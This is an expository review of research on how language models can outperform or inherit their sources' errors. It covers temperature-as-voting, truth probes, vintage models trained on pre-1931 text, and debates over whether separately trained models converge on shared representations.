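Software generates text by picking each token at random, using the probabilities the model assigns. It usually adjusts these probabilities first with a setting called temperature. At temperature T, it raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and a temperature near zero makes the software almost always pick the most probable token.

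At temperature 1, a model trained on the almanacs gives the number of planets as "seven" with probability 0.7 and as "six" with probability 0.3. At temperature 0.5, the probability of "seven" rises to about 0.84, and at temperature 0.1 to about 0.9998. A low temperature therefore works much like a majority vote among the authors.

Such a vote can be far more accurate than the individual voters, or far less. Suppose 101 sources independently answer a question that has two possible answers. If each has a 60 per cent chance of being right, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time, but if each has a 40 per cent chance, the majority is right only about 2 per cent of the time. If 100 of the sources copied the other one, the majority is right exactly as often as that source.

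When a question has many possible answers, a vote among sources can pick the right one even if most of the sources are wrong. If 20 of 100 sources give the right answer and the other 80 are spread evenly over 40 wrong ones, the right answer gets 20 votes and each wrong answer gets two.

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves that, in a simple case, a model can do better than its best source only if we sample at a temperature below 1, which acts like a majority vote among the sources. The proof assumes that every source is equally likely to answer any given question, and that the model learns the mixture of their answers perfectly. At temperature 1, the model's expected score is then the average of the sources' scores, which can't be higher than the best source's score.

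A model learns to recognise who is writing, as Andreas's network did, so the vote includes only authors who could plausibly have written the text so far. If a prompt reads like a page from an astrologer's almanac, sampling at a low temperature gives the majority opinion of astrologers.

### Chess models that beat the players they learned from

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess games people had played on the website Lichess. They trained networks with 50 million parameters to predict the text of a game, one character at a time. One network was trained only on games between players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and another up to 1500. Players with higher ratings tend to win more. None of the networks received the ratings or the rules of chess.

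To rate a network, the researchers had it play 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, set to three different levels. The network lost a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts. At a temperature of 0.001, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached around 1500. At temperature 1, neither did better than the best players it was trained on. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't surpass its best training players at any temperature.

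The improvement came mostly from a small number of positions. In games played by the first network, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised its estimated chance of winning by only about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This makes sense if weak players usually choose reasonable moves and occasionally blunder. Different players blunder in different ways, so the most common move in a position is usually not a blunder.

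Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but that a player rated 1500 doesn't resemble a player rated 2000 who makes random mistakes. As evidence, they found that players in the higher-rated sets chose less varied moves in common positions. This evidence is fairly weak, because stronger players would also choose less varied moves if they found the best move more often. The researchers claim only that low temperature removes errors, and say they have no evidence that it produces solutions no expert could have devised.

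### When sources know different things

Real writers tend to answer different questions. Lawyers write more about law than cryptographers do, and this can make a model more accurate even without a vote. Suppose a lawyer is right about law 90 per cent of the time and about cryptography 30 per cent of the time, and a cryptographer's rates are reversed. On an equal mix of questions, each is right 60 per cent of the time. If each writes 90 per cent of the text in their own field, a model that matches the text at temperature 1 is right 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 84 per cent of the time. If they write equally often about both fields, the model is right only 60 per cent of the time.

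Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, studied this effect with an imaginary world of facts about people and places. They copied the structure of a real database but invented the names, so that no network could have met the facts before. Simulated experts then wrote paragraphs about this world, and GPT-2 learned from them:

- When 100 experts each knew a random 20 per cent of the facts and made independent errors about the rest, the model answered more than 80 per cent of questions correctly at temperature zero. At temperature 1, it did about as well as a single expert.
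- When each expert specialised in certain topics and wrote mostly about those, the model became almost perfectly accurate given enough experts, even if each knew only 1 per cent of the facts. Accuracy fell as experts wrote more about topics they didn't know.
- The hardest questions required two facts that no single expert knew, such as the occupation of a certain town's mayor when one expert knows the mayor's name and another knows her occupation. A larger model, with 1 billion parameters, answered 34 per cent of these correctly, compared with 20 per cent for a simple guessing method. When it could write out the intermediate step, it answered more than 60 per cent correctly.

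The last result goes beyond voting, because nobody had given the right answer. But the model still only combined facts that somebody had written down. Abreu and colleagues say their framework doesn't cover discovering new skills.

### Errors that follow a rule

Independent errors are easier to overcome than shared ones. People who learn from the same textbook or hold the same theory tend to make the same mistakes, and those mistakes are consistent with each other. Sutskever's argument from compression suggests that training should still favour the truth if the truth has the shorter description. Krestnikov (2026) tested a related idea in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* by training networks from scratch on mathematics problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one.

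Krestnikov compared the probability of the correct solution with that of all the wrong ones combined, so a share of 50 per cent means the network has no preference. Comparing the correct solution with a single wrong one could be misleading. For example, a problem might have 12 possible wrong solutions, and the network might be unable to predict which one the corpus contains. If the network matches the frequencies in the corpus, it gives the correct solution a probability of 0.5 and each wrong one about 0.04. It then seems to prefer the correct solution to any single wrong one, although the wrong solutions together are just as probable.

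In the largest of the main networks, with 86 million parameters, the correct solution's share was 59 per cent when the errors were random and about 49 per cent when one false rule produced all the errors for a type of problem. Larger networks, with up to 3 billion parameters, gave similar results.

Krestnikov also varied how easily a network could predict which wrong answer the corpus would give. When the wrong answer depended on a single visible digit, the correct solution's share fell to about 44 per cent, though this could be because the network was less confident about the arithmetic, not because it favoured the false answers. The network did favour the correct answer over one false rule, which changed only the first multiplication in a solution, and Krestnikov has no explanation for that.

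A preference of 59 to 41 is small, but random errors do less harm in practice than it suggests. When the network always chose the most probable next character, it solved 53 per cent of new problems after training with random errors and 36 per cent after training with a consistent false rule. Random errors spread probability over different wrong answers, so the correct answer could be the most probable one even if the network gave it little or no extra probability.

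These results count against the idea that compression alone favours truth, since a consistent false rule can be about as short as the true one. But they come from one researcher's artificial corpora, in which the false rules had few consequences. A network trained only on isolated exercises never sees outside reports that conflict with a false rule. A false theory of astronomy, by contrast, eventually conflicts with reports from navigators and telescope makers, and a learner that tries to compress everything then has to store the exceptions.

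### Truthfulness as a trait of the writer

A model might also do better than a vote by learning which writers are reliable. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) suggests that truthful writers share features, such as a formal style or agreement about certain facts. A model could learn to recognise this group, which the paper calls a truthful persona, because doing so helps it predict what a writer will say next.

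They tested the idea on Alpaca, an early chat model, using TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer with a misconception. Probes could predict from the question alone whether Alpaca's answer would be truthful, scoring about 65 per cent on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. The researchers then trained Alpaca on truthful answers to some of the questions and tested it on unrelated ones. An automatic judge rated 39 per cent of its answers truthful before this training and 74 per cent afterwards. Human judges rated 32 per cent truthful before and 58 per cent afterwards.

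Since the training questions contained no facts that would help with the test questions, the model must have learned something more general. It may only have learned to answer "no" more often, which is often right on TruthfulQA. On a different set of misconceptions, the same training raised the share of truthful answers only from 54 to 59 per cent, well within the margin of error. Training Alpaca on false answers had a clearer effect, lowering that share to 31 per cent.

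Joshi and colleagues got better evidence from an artificial world of arithmetic. Each operator had a true meaning, such as addition, and a false one, such as subtraction, so that 3 and 2 could give either 5 or 1. A letter at the start of each equation identified its writer. In one corpus, writers nearly always used either the true meanings or the false ones. In another, every writer was right about some operators and wrong about others.

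The researchers then added new writers whose equations covered only three of the four operators, and checked what the network predicted for the fourth. With the first corpus, it predicted that a writer who had been truthful about three operators would also be truthful about the fourth. With the second, it predicted that the most truthful new writer would get the fourth operator wrong, because the most similar writer in the corpus had got it wrong.

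Probes could recover both the true answer and the false one from the network's state just before it answered, whichever writer it was imitating. The network apparently calculated both and then gave the one that fit the writer. This fits the account of the weather diaries, in which learning how people report a temperature also requires learning the temperature.

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) shows how such a distinction could develop during training. In the paper's data, true statements tend to appear with other true statements and false ones with false ones, so recognising that the first statement on a page is false helps predict the next. A single-layer network memorised individual facts within a few training steps. It learned to separate true statements from false ones only much later, and this improved its predictions.

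In both accounts, "true" means what a recognisable group of reliable writers says. Joshi and colleagues call text truthful if it agrees with what most experts in a field accept. A model trained on a library from 1600 could learn to be truthful in this sense by following careful astronomers rather than careless ones, and it would still count the Sun and Moon among seven planets.

### Probes for truth

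Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported in 2023 that a linear probe could separate true statements from false ones across several subjects. If a single direction in a network's representations marked truth in general, the network would have more than a record of who says what. Later research has found that some probes transfer well to new subjects and others fail completely.

A probe might succeed by picking up on wording instead of truth. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) checked for this by training classifiers on the words alone. Probes trained on comparisons of numbers and tested on Spanish translations were right 97 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for the word-only classifiers. But when the training statements all said that one number is larger than another and the test statements said that one is smaller, the probe was right 7 per cent of the time on a model with 13 billion parameters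 and 55 per cent of the time on one with 70 billion.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found a similar reversal. They trained probes on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on sentences like "The city of Paris is not in Australia." In the early layers of an 8-billion-parameter model, the probes scored nearly every true negated sentence below the false ones, as we would expect if they detected whether the city and the country belong together. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe handled negation well.

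Probes did worse on more complicated statements at every layer. Poulis and colleagues measured success as the chance that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5. A probe trained on lists of two cities to judge how many are in a given country scored only 0.57 on lists of five. A probe trained directly on lists of five scored 0.82, so the information was there, but in a different form. Even with a simple fact, adding the question "Is the following correct?" beforehand turned the best direction almost at right angles to the original one.

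Other results are also mixed. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that probes trained on simple facts also worked when "and" or "or" joined two facts. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) tested a range of tasks and found that probes trained on one task generally failed to transfer to another. Poulis and colleagues also cite earlier work in which probes transferred better after training on more than 40 data sets.

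It seems clear that these models contain information about whether many simple statements are true, but doubtful that they represent truth in a single way. A probe that detected what reliable writers say would also do as well on these tests as one that detected the truth, because almost everyone who writes about Paris puts it in the right country. To tell the two probes apart, we need statements that the model's reliable sources got wrong and that we know are false, and old books contain many of them.

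### A model that stops in 1930

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a language model trained on text from before 1931. They call such models "vintage", a term they credit to Owain Evans. Talkie has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court decisions. They chose this cutoff because works from before 1931 are out of copyright in the United States.

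They also trained a modern twin of Talkie on recent web pages, using the same design and the same amount of computing power. This resembles the test of changing the writers to see whether the model changes. Talkie did worse than its twin on standard tests of knowledge. Removing the questions that would make no sense to someone in 1930 cut the difference roughly in half, and the two models did about equally well at understanding language and handling numbers.

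Levine and colleagues suspect that the remaining difference comes partly from the subjects people wrote about and partly from bad transcription, so it doesn't necessarily reflect the outlook of 1930. Software transcribed most of the text from scanned pages and often produced gibberish. In a separate experiment, models trained on such transcriptions learned only 30 per cent as efficiently as models trained on transcriptions by people. Simple automatic corrections raised this to 70 per cent.

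To test how well talkie could anticipate later events, Levine and colleagues gave it nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times*. They measured how improbable each description was under the model, in bits per byte of text. Descriptions of events after 1930 were more improbable on average, especially for the 1950s and 1960s, after which the average levelled off. Descriptions of later events also contain newer words and names, so it is hard to say how much of the increase is due to the events themselves.

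The most interesting test was computer programming, because no one had written a program for a digital computer by 1930. The researchers showed vintage models a few short Python programs, then gave them 100 attempts at a new problem. The models did far worse than modern ones, though larger vintage models did slightly better than smaller ones. Their correct answers were all one-line programs or small changes to the examples.

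In the best example, talkie received a program that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and had to write one that decodes it. It copied the encoding line and changed a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions, but one correct edit in up to 100 attempts is weak evidence of understanding.

Later facts also leaked into the training text through documents with wrong dates and old books with modern introductions. A smaller version of talkie could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list laws he signed. The full version has some information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. A correct prediction from talkie is therefore suspicious unless we can show that no leaked document contained the answer.

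The chat version of talkie has had further modern influence. The researchers used examples from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias to teach it to answer questions, but they also used two recent Claude models, one to grade its replies and one to hold practice conversations with it. After this training, an earlier version wrote in numbered lists like those on modern websites. Willison (2026) notes that the team also released the version without this training, under a free licence, and it is the better one for experiments.

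### Could a model have discovered general relativity?

Levine and colleagues report that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could independently discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Talkie can't be used for this test because its training text includes 15 years of discussion of the theory. *History LLMs* describes another family of vintage models that comes closer to the 1911 cutoff. These models have 4 billion parameters and were trained on 80 billion tokens of text up to 1913.

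Hassabis's question is a good one because much of what Einstein needed was already in print. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit turns about 43 seconds of arc a century faster than Newton's theory predicts. Mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces, and Einstein had argued that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects. But many of these works were in German, French or Italian, so a model trained mainly on English would be at a disadvantage.

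Michael Hla's project Machina Mirabilis tries something similar with slightly earlier physics. His GPT-1900 models learned from about 22 billion tokens of mostly nineteenth-century text, followed by extra physics texts. According to the model card *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, he then used reinforcement learning to train the model to explain why nineteenth-century physics fails to account for certain observations. These include the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and the spectrum of light from hot objects.

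That version scored 0.58 on Hla's physics evaluation, and according to the card, a later version did better. The score doesn't establish that the model discovered anything. Somebody who knows the modern answers chose the observations, which removes one of the hardest parts of the original problem. A physicist in 1900 had to decide which of many unexplained results were signs of a new theory and which were bad measurements. Training with rewards can also steer a model towards an answer that its texts would never have suggested, depending on how the rewards are calculated.

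The standard base model was also trained on some text from after 1900, according to the card *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*. Hla developed the physics reasoners from a model whose training data included physics texts from up to 1905, according to *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*. By then, Max Planck had explained the spectrum of hot objects by assuming that they emit energy in fixed amounts. Hla has since trained a separate version only on texts from before 1900, which is the right one to use for any claim about discovery.

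### Why a vintage model might fail

A model trained on text up to 1911 might fail to find general relativity for at least three reasons. It might be too small or trained on too little text, it might lack a crucial observation, or it might have learned concepts from that text that make the right theory hard to reach.

The number of planets has changed both because of a new observation and because of a new definition. Most books from the 1920s say eight, because nobody had yet found Pluto. Books from the 1990s say nine. Books today say eight again, because astronomers changed their definition of a planet in 2006. A model trained on text up to 1929 would need a new observation to account for the count of nine. A model trained on text up to 1999 already has that observation, but would need a different definition of a planet to reach today's answer.

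We could separate the explanations by training a set of models that differ in one respect at a time:

| Change to the model with text up to 1911 | Expected result if this is what was missing |
|---|---|
| A larger network and more text from the same period | Success improves steadily with size |
| Later measurements, such as the bending of starlight that astronomers observed in 1919, described in the language of 1911 | Even the original network improves |
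| The same experiments and measurements, with descriptions that don't assume Newton's absolute space and time | The network improves with no new observations |

Testing every combination would be best, because a large network might overcome inherited concepts that defeat a small one. A writer who knows relativity could easily include hints in the rewritten descriptions, so a vintage model could do the rewriting. A control model could learn from text in which the vintage model had rewritten an unrelated subject. Einstein found the theory before anyone had measured the bending of starlight, so if a model had read the same papers as he had and still failed, a lack of observations could hardly be the main reason.

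Before any of this, researchers could run an easier check by explaining general relativity in the prompt and asking the model to work out a consequence that the explanation doesn't mention. A model that can't do this is probably too weak to have found the theory itself, whatever concepts it inherited. The programming test is a check of this kind, since the vintage models were shown examples of Python and could still write only the simplest programs. Their slow improvement with size also suggests that today's vintage models are mainly too small, and that their failures are so far little evidence about the limits of what people knew in 1930.

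## Measurements of whether separately trained models grow alike

Comparing talkie with its modern twin shows what changes when a model learns from different writers. Other researchers have compared dozens of models to find out whether networks with different designs and training data arrange the same things in the same way. Any similarity may come from learning about the same world, but it may also come from shared training texts, similar designs or inherited human categories.

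### A score for shared neighbours

Two networks can store the same information in different vectors, so researchers compare which items each network places close together. Much of the dispute is about one measure, the mutual nearest-neighbour score:

1. Choose n items that both models can process. To compare a vision model with a language model, use n pictures and a caption for each.
2. For each item, list the k other items whose vectors are closest to it in the first model. Make a second list for the other model.
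3. Count the items that appear on both lists and divide by k.
4. Average the results over all n items.

Suppose we have five captioned pictures, and each model turns its input into a single number instead of a long vector. With k = 2, we get:

| Item | Vision model | Language model | Nearest two (vision) | Nearest two (language) | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighthouse | 1 | 4 | windmill, cathedral | ferry, canoe | 0 |
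| Windmill | 2 | 8 | lighthouse, cathedral | cathedral, lighthouse | 2 |
| Cathedral | 4 | 9 | windmill, lighthouse | windmill, lighthouse | 2 |
| Ferry | 8 | 2 | canoe, cathedral | canoe, lighthouse | 1 |
| Canoe | 9 | 1 | ferry, cathedral | ferry, lighthouse | 1 |

The two models share 6 of 10 neighbours, so the score is 0.6. Most of the mismatch comes from the lighthouse, which the vision model places near tall buildings and the language model places near boats.

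A score of 0.6 is only slightly above chance here. With four other items to choose from, random lists would score 0.5 on average. In general, the chance score is k/(n − 1). If k were 4, every list would contain all the other items, and the score would be 1 whatever the models had learned. The score therefore means little unless we know both k and n.

### The evidence for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis

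Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models that differed in design, training objective and data. They grouped the models by how well they did on a range of visual tasks, then used photographs of places to measure how similar the models in each group were. The strongest models resembled one another closely, while the weak ones varied more.

They then compared vision models with language models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its arrangement of the captions resembled the vision models' arrangement of the pictures. Better vision models also resembled the language models more. The vision models most similar to language models were versions of CLIP, which learns from pictures paired with text, but they became less similar after further training to classify images.

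The scores only reached about 0.16. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports that the test compared ten nearest neighbours (k = 10) across 1,024 picture-caption pairs, so the chance score was about 0.01. On average, a picture's ten nearest pictures and its caption's ten nearest captions had about 1.6 items in common, compared with 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between 0.16 and a perfect score of 1 is noise or a real disagreement between the models.

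"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" takes its name from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave, who see only the shadows of things outside. In this analogy, pictures and text are the shadows of the real world. The paper proposes the three causes of convergence described earlier: the demands of many tasks, the greater capacity of large networks, and a preference for simple solutions, which it predicts will strengthen as networks grow.

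Greater capacity and a preference for simplicity would make networks converge even if their training data described an imaginary world. Having to perform many tasks connects a network to the real world only if the tasks themselves are connected to it, and people choose the tasks. Ramidi and Scharp add that all three causes explain why similarity might increase, but not why separately trained models are similar at all.

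Huh and colleagues acknowledge that robotics hasn't yet shown the same convergence, and that a system with one narrow job may find shortcuts that have little to do with reality. They add that models might also converge because researchers try to build systems that think like people, or because the available hardware favours certain designs.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" predicts that larger models should exaggerate the biases in their data less and reflect them more accurately. But a model that reproduces its sources' slant exactly still has that slant, so this kind of convergence would make the model a better record of its sources without making its perspective independent of theirs.

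### Scores that rise with a model's size

Bigger models can appear more similar even if they have nothing in common. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show this in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* and identify two reasons, which they call width and depth.

Some measures of similarity, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), compare the whole pattern of relations among the items. When the vectors have many entries and there are few items, CKA scores are above zero even for random vectors. This chance level grows roughly in proportion to the vectors' width (their number of entries) divided by the number of items. In the comparisons of language and vision models, some vectors had eight times as many entries as there were picture-caption pairs. The chance level of the nearest-neighbour score is k/(n − 1), where k is the number of neighbours compared and n is the number of items,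 so it doesn't depend on width.

Researchers don't know in advance which layers of two models correspond, so they usually compare every pair of layers and report the highest score. Two 12-layer models have 144 such pairs, and two 48-layer models have 2,304. The highest of 2,304 chance results tends to be higher than the highest of 144, so deeper models (those with more layers) can score higher without being more alike.

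Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects as follows:

1. Shuffle the captions so that they no longer match the pictures, compare every pair of layers and keep the highest score.
2. Repeat this many times and find the level that the shuffled scores exceed only 5 per cent of the time.
3. Change any real score at or below this level to zero, and rescale the others so that a perfect score is still 1.

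For example, if the real score is 0.50 and the level from shuffling is 0.40, the corrected score is (0.50 − 0.40)/(1 − 0.40), or about 0.17.

Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between CKA scores and the language models' skill was 0.86 before the correction and 0.45 after it, and the corrected scores no longer rose systematically with size. For the nearest-neighbour score, the correlation stayed near 0.85. As the models got stronger, their representations became more alike in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart the items were.

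Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, in which networks converge only on shared local neighbourhoods. They present it as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis. Networks with identical geometries would also have identical neighbourhoods, but networks can share neighbourhoods without sharing a geometry.

The correction only slightly weakens the original evidence, which came mostly from the nearest-neighbour score. Koepke and colleagues note that Huh's team had already found only a weak trend with CKA. The correction matters more for claims that the models' whole geometries are converging.

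### From a thousand items to fifteen million

Koepke and colleagues object to the nearest-neighbour score, or at least to using it on so few items. In a sample of 1,024 items, an item's ten nearest neighbours may not resemble it closely, so two models can agree on those neighbours and still differ on finer distinctions. For example, if the sample contains only one other boat, both models may pick it as a canoe's nearest neighbour because there is nothing closer.

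To test this, they kept the 1,024 original items and looked for their neighbours in much larger collections, after removing near-duplicates. When they compared each item's 10 nearest neighbours, the score for one vision model (DINOv2) and one language model (OpenLlama) fell from 0.135 on 1,024 items to 0.008 on 15 million. When they compared only the single nearest neighbour, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001.

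A larger collection makes the test harder because each model can find much closer neighbours, and the two models may reasonably choose different ones. For a photograph of a car, the vision model might choose another car in the same pose, while the language model chooses a caption about the same make of car.

Any pair of models might score lower on a harder test, so the best evidence comes from pairs that process the same kind of input. With the larger collections, pairs of language models and pairs of vision models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. This shows that the models have consistent fine structure, and that the structure of pictures differs from that of captions.

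Even the score of 0.008 is about 12,000 times the chance score for 15 million items, so the fine structures of the two models are related, but very weakly. Koepke and colleagues reply that comparison with chance is the wrong test, because models with the same representation would agree at every scale.

Koepke and colleagues also found that the score stayed stable when k, the number of neighbours compared, was always 1 per cent of the collection. They disagree with Gröger and colleagues about whether a neighbourhood of that size is local. Gröger and colleagues used ten neighbours out of 1,024, which is about 1 per cent, and call this local because the score depends only on which items are nearest. Koepke and colleagues call it coarse, because 1 per cent of 15 million is 150,000 items, enough to hold an entire category. They argue that the "local" similarity that survived Gröger's correction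 and the "global" similarity that disappeared both reflect the same rough overlap.

The two teams' measurements are compatible. Gröger and colleagues show that models agree more about ranks than about distances, and Koepke and colleagues show that this agreement between pictures and text is mostly about broad groups. The Aristotelian hypothesis is therefore well supported for neighbourhoods of about 1 per cent of all items, but poorly supported for neighbourhoods of only the closest few.

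### Longer captions and stronger models

A poor match between a vision model and a language model may reflect details missing from the captions rather than a difference between the models. The caption "a lighthouse in Maine", for example, omits the colour of the tower and the state of the sea, which are visible in the image. Huh and colleagues found that more detailed captions increased similarity, which suggests that missing details explain part of the mismatch.

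Koepke and colleagues tested how caption length affects the similarity between language and vision models by generating captions of up to 500 words for pictures in ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into categories. Similarity increased with caption length at first but stopped increasing at between 100 and 250 words. They used the similarity between pairs of vision models as a benchmark for the best possible result. Language and vision models reached 51 to 58 per cent of that level on a measure that compares the order of all the distances between items. They reached 83 to 92 per cent on CKA, which gives more weight to the main differences between items.

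Koepke and colleagues conclude that the models arrange information differently and aren't just missing some of it. This is plausible, but researchers usually average a long caption's tokens into one vector, which could blur the extra details. Comparing language models with each other wouldn't reveal this, because they would all lose details in the same way.

Some of their own results also complicate the claim that models agree about broad categories and disagree within them. When they compared only pictures within one category, the similarity between language and vision models was 77 to 85 per cent of that between two vision models. When they compared only the averages of whole categories, it was about 84 per cent (0.79 compared with 0.94). By this measure, the models agreed about as much within categories as between them. Their clearest evidence for coarse agreement is that similarity was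 highest, at 0.75, when they kept only the three main directions in which the vectors varied, and fell to 0.55 when they added the rest.

The original hypothesis also predicts that language models will resemble vision models more as they improve. Koepke and colleagues tested this with 55 language models. They fitted a line relating the older models' scores on tests of reasoning and knowledge to their similarity to DINOv2, a vision model, then used it to predict the similarity of the newer models. These predictions were less accurate than using the newer models' average similarity for every newer model. The newer models scored higher on the tests but were not much more similar to DINOv2.

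The original trend partly continued on two tests closer to ordinary text prediction. The vision models also stayed the same throughout, which may limit how similar the two kinds of model can become, however good the language model is. Larger versions of DINOv2 made no difference, but nobody has yet tested whether the trend continues when both kinds of model improve together.

### Translating between models without a dictionary

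The evidence of shared structure is stronger for two models of text. Ramidi and Scharp describe vec2vec, a method that Jha and colleagues published in 2025. It translates one text model's vectors into another's without examples of matching vectors, the original text, or access to the first model. The translations had a cosine similarity of up to about 0.92 with the correct vectors (1 means that two vectors point in the same direction). They also retained enough information to reconstruct some of the text.

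This result is relevant to Putnam's permutation argument because ordinary language, unlike Othello's symmetrical board, seems irregular enough that one can usually tell which item is which from their relations alone. But text models learn from much of the same writing, so a successful translation between them is weak evidence that they have captured the world that writing describes.

Matching pictures with words is harder, but Ramidi and Scharp report that Schnaus and colleagues did it without any paired examples. With only ten categories, they could try every possible matching, and in the best case they matched all ten correctly. A method that can handle larger problems identified 51 per cent of small pictures correctly in a test where guessing would get 10 per cent. Koepke and colleagues caution that such results come from small sets of categories and don't extend to realistic collections.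 This fits their finding that pictures and captions share a rough structure, which is enough to distinguish categories as different as ships and frogs.

To explain the pattern, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) propose in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* that an item's vector is roughly a weighted sum of a few attributes plus noise. For example, a model might represent a canoe as 0.6 × boat + 0.5 × narrow + 0.5 × wooden. In their account, an item has the same attributes in every model, but the vector and weight for each attribute differ between models.

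This would explain why models agree more about neighbours than about distances. Distances always depend on how attributes are weighted, but some things stay neighbours under almost any weighting. A canoe and a kayak do, because they share so many attributes. A lighthouse shares its height with a windmill and its location with a ferry, so its nearest neighbour depends on which attribute counts for more.

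Bangachev and colleagues tested the idea by training sparse autoencoders, which re-express each vector as a combination of a few entries from a long list. This usually made different models' vectors more similar, especially when one model processed pictures and the other text. Subtracting each model's average vector also made every pair more similar, which suggests that some differences between models are only differences in where zero is set, like the difference between Celsius and Kelvin.

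A third experiment compared text models on common and rare English words. The models were more similar on common words, and the shortfall in similarity on rarer words grew roughly in proportion to one over the square root of their frequency, much as sampling error does. More text should reduce this kind of error, but the models would then converge on what people write about a word, including any mistake that most writers make.

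Bangachev and colleagues' account competes with the one based on pointwise mutual information (PMI), which Huh's team derived for an idealised world. Bangachev's team points out that a vector with a few thousand entries may not be able to reproduce a table of PMI values covering billions of items. Their evidence comes from models with at most 4 billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading models. The evidence also doesn't show where the attributes come from. Their model could use both "wooden", which describes what a canoe is made of, and "weed", which describes how gardeners feel about a plant.

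### Networks that predict the same simulated environment

The models discussed so far learned from pictures or text. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, compared networks that predict how an environment will change after a given action. They used five simulated environments, including a maze, a block to push and a piece of rope. In each one, they trained several predictors with the same design but with input from different vision models.

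The researchers measured each predictor's similarity to a reference predictor chosen for its success at planning. During training, predictors that used SigLIP or MAE, two quite different vision models, became more similar to the reference in most environments. Predictors that used ResNet, an older type of vision model, stayed much less similar.

Training on the same environment seems to have created new similarities between the predictors, beyond any they may have inherited from their vision models. Similarity between the predictors usually fell at the start of training, when they first transformed their input, and often rose again later. The predictors didn't generally become more like their own vision models during that rise. However, longer training didn't steadily increase the similarity between predictors.

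Li and colleagues also joined the first three layers of one predictor to the last three of another, training only small adapters to connect them. In the maze, the combined predictors reached the goal in 72 to 90 per cent of tests. In a harder environment with a wall, four combinations reached it in 42 to 64 per cent of tests, but the two that began with the MAE predictor almost never did. This is better evidence of shared structure than a similarity score, because the second half of one network could use what the first half of another had calculated.

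Li and colleagues attribute the ResNet result to the model's different design. The ResNet was also the worst planner in all but one environment, so poor performance may explain some of the difference. All the predictors in an environment learned from the same records, so the experiment can't show whether predictors that had explored it separately would agree.

### What agreement would be about

Even if two models had identical geometries, we would still need to know what those geometries describe. Ramidi and Scharp accept that separately trained models share structure. They take no position on whether that structure is accurate, and they reject the claim that it captures reality at the most fundamental level.

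Dragons are their best example. In the models' vector spaces, the English word "dragon" is close to "serpent" and "monster", the Portuguese word is close to "serpente" and "monstro", and pictures of dragons are close to pictures of serpents and monsters. Models can therefore agree about dragons across languages and kinds of data, even though dragons don't exist. A defender of the Platonic hypothesis can correctly reply that stories and paintings of dragons are part of the world, and that the models describe these accurately. But then agreement between models doesn't tell us whether they have learned about animals or about stories.

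They also repeat an experiment described by John Locke. If you warm one hand and cool the other, then put both in water at room temperature, the water feels cold to the warmed hand and hot to the cooled one. "Hot" and "cold" partly describe the person, so models could agree about these words because people have similar bodies.

*Reality and Practice*, another response from 2026, accepts the measurements but rejects the Platonic interpretation. It points out that the mathematics compares only relations between items, and that the endpoint Huh's team derived is a statistic of the data. Following Ludwig Wittgenstein's later philosophy, it treats categories as useful groupings that people maintain through what they do, within limits set by the physical world. On this view, the shared geometry reflects human practice at one time and should shift when that practice changes, such as when astronomers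 redefined "planet" in 2006. If a model's geometry for mass and charge stayed the same through such changes while its geometry for planets and weeds moved, each interpretation would be right about part of the geometry.

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, ask what makes an internal state represent one thing rather than another. They draw on a problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose a state occurs when a network sees a dog, and also when it sees a horse in bad light. We want to say that the state represents dogs and that the network has mistaken the horse for one. But if a state represents whatever it occurs with, it represents "dog or horse in bad light", and the network never makes a mistake. Similarity scores can't resolve this, because two networks that both confuse the horse with a dog will still score as similar.

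Landau and Keren suggest looking at what a state does, including how later parts of the network use it and how it contributes to success or failure. For example, changing Othello-GPT's state for one disc changed which moves the network made. Most evidence so far for the Platonic hypothesis is about how networks arrange items rather than how they use that arrangement.

These criticisms count most against an ambitious version of the hypothesis. Landau and Keren acknowledge a more modest reading, in which models converge on a statistical model of whatever generates their observations. Huh and colleagues say that the "events" in their mathematical argument can be any variable that indexes observations, with no further physical meaning. On this reading, they still need to show that the similarity comes from the world rather than from the people who recorded it, but not that models have found the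 fundamental structure of reality.

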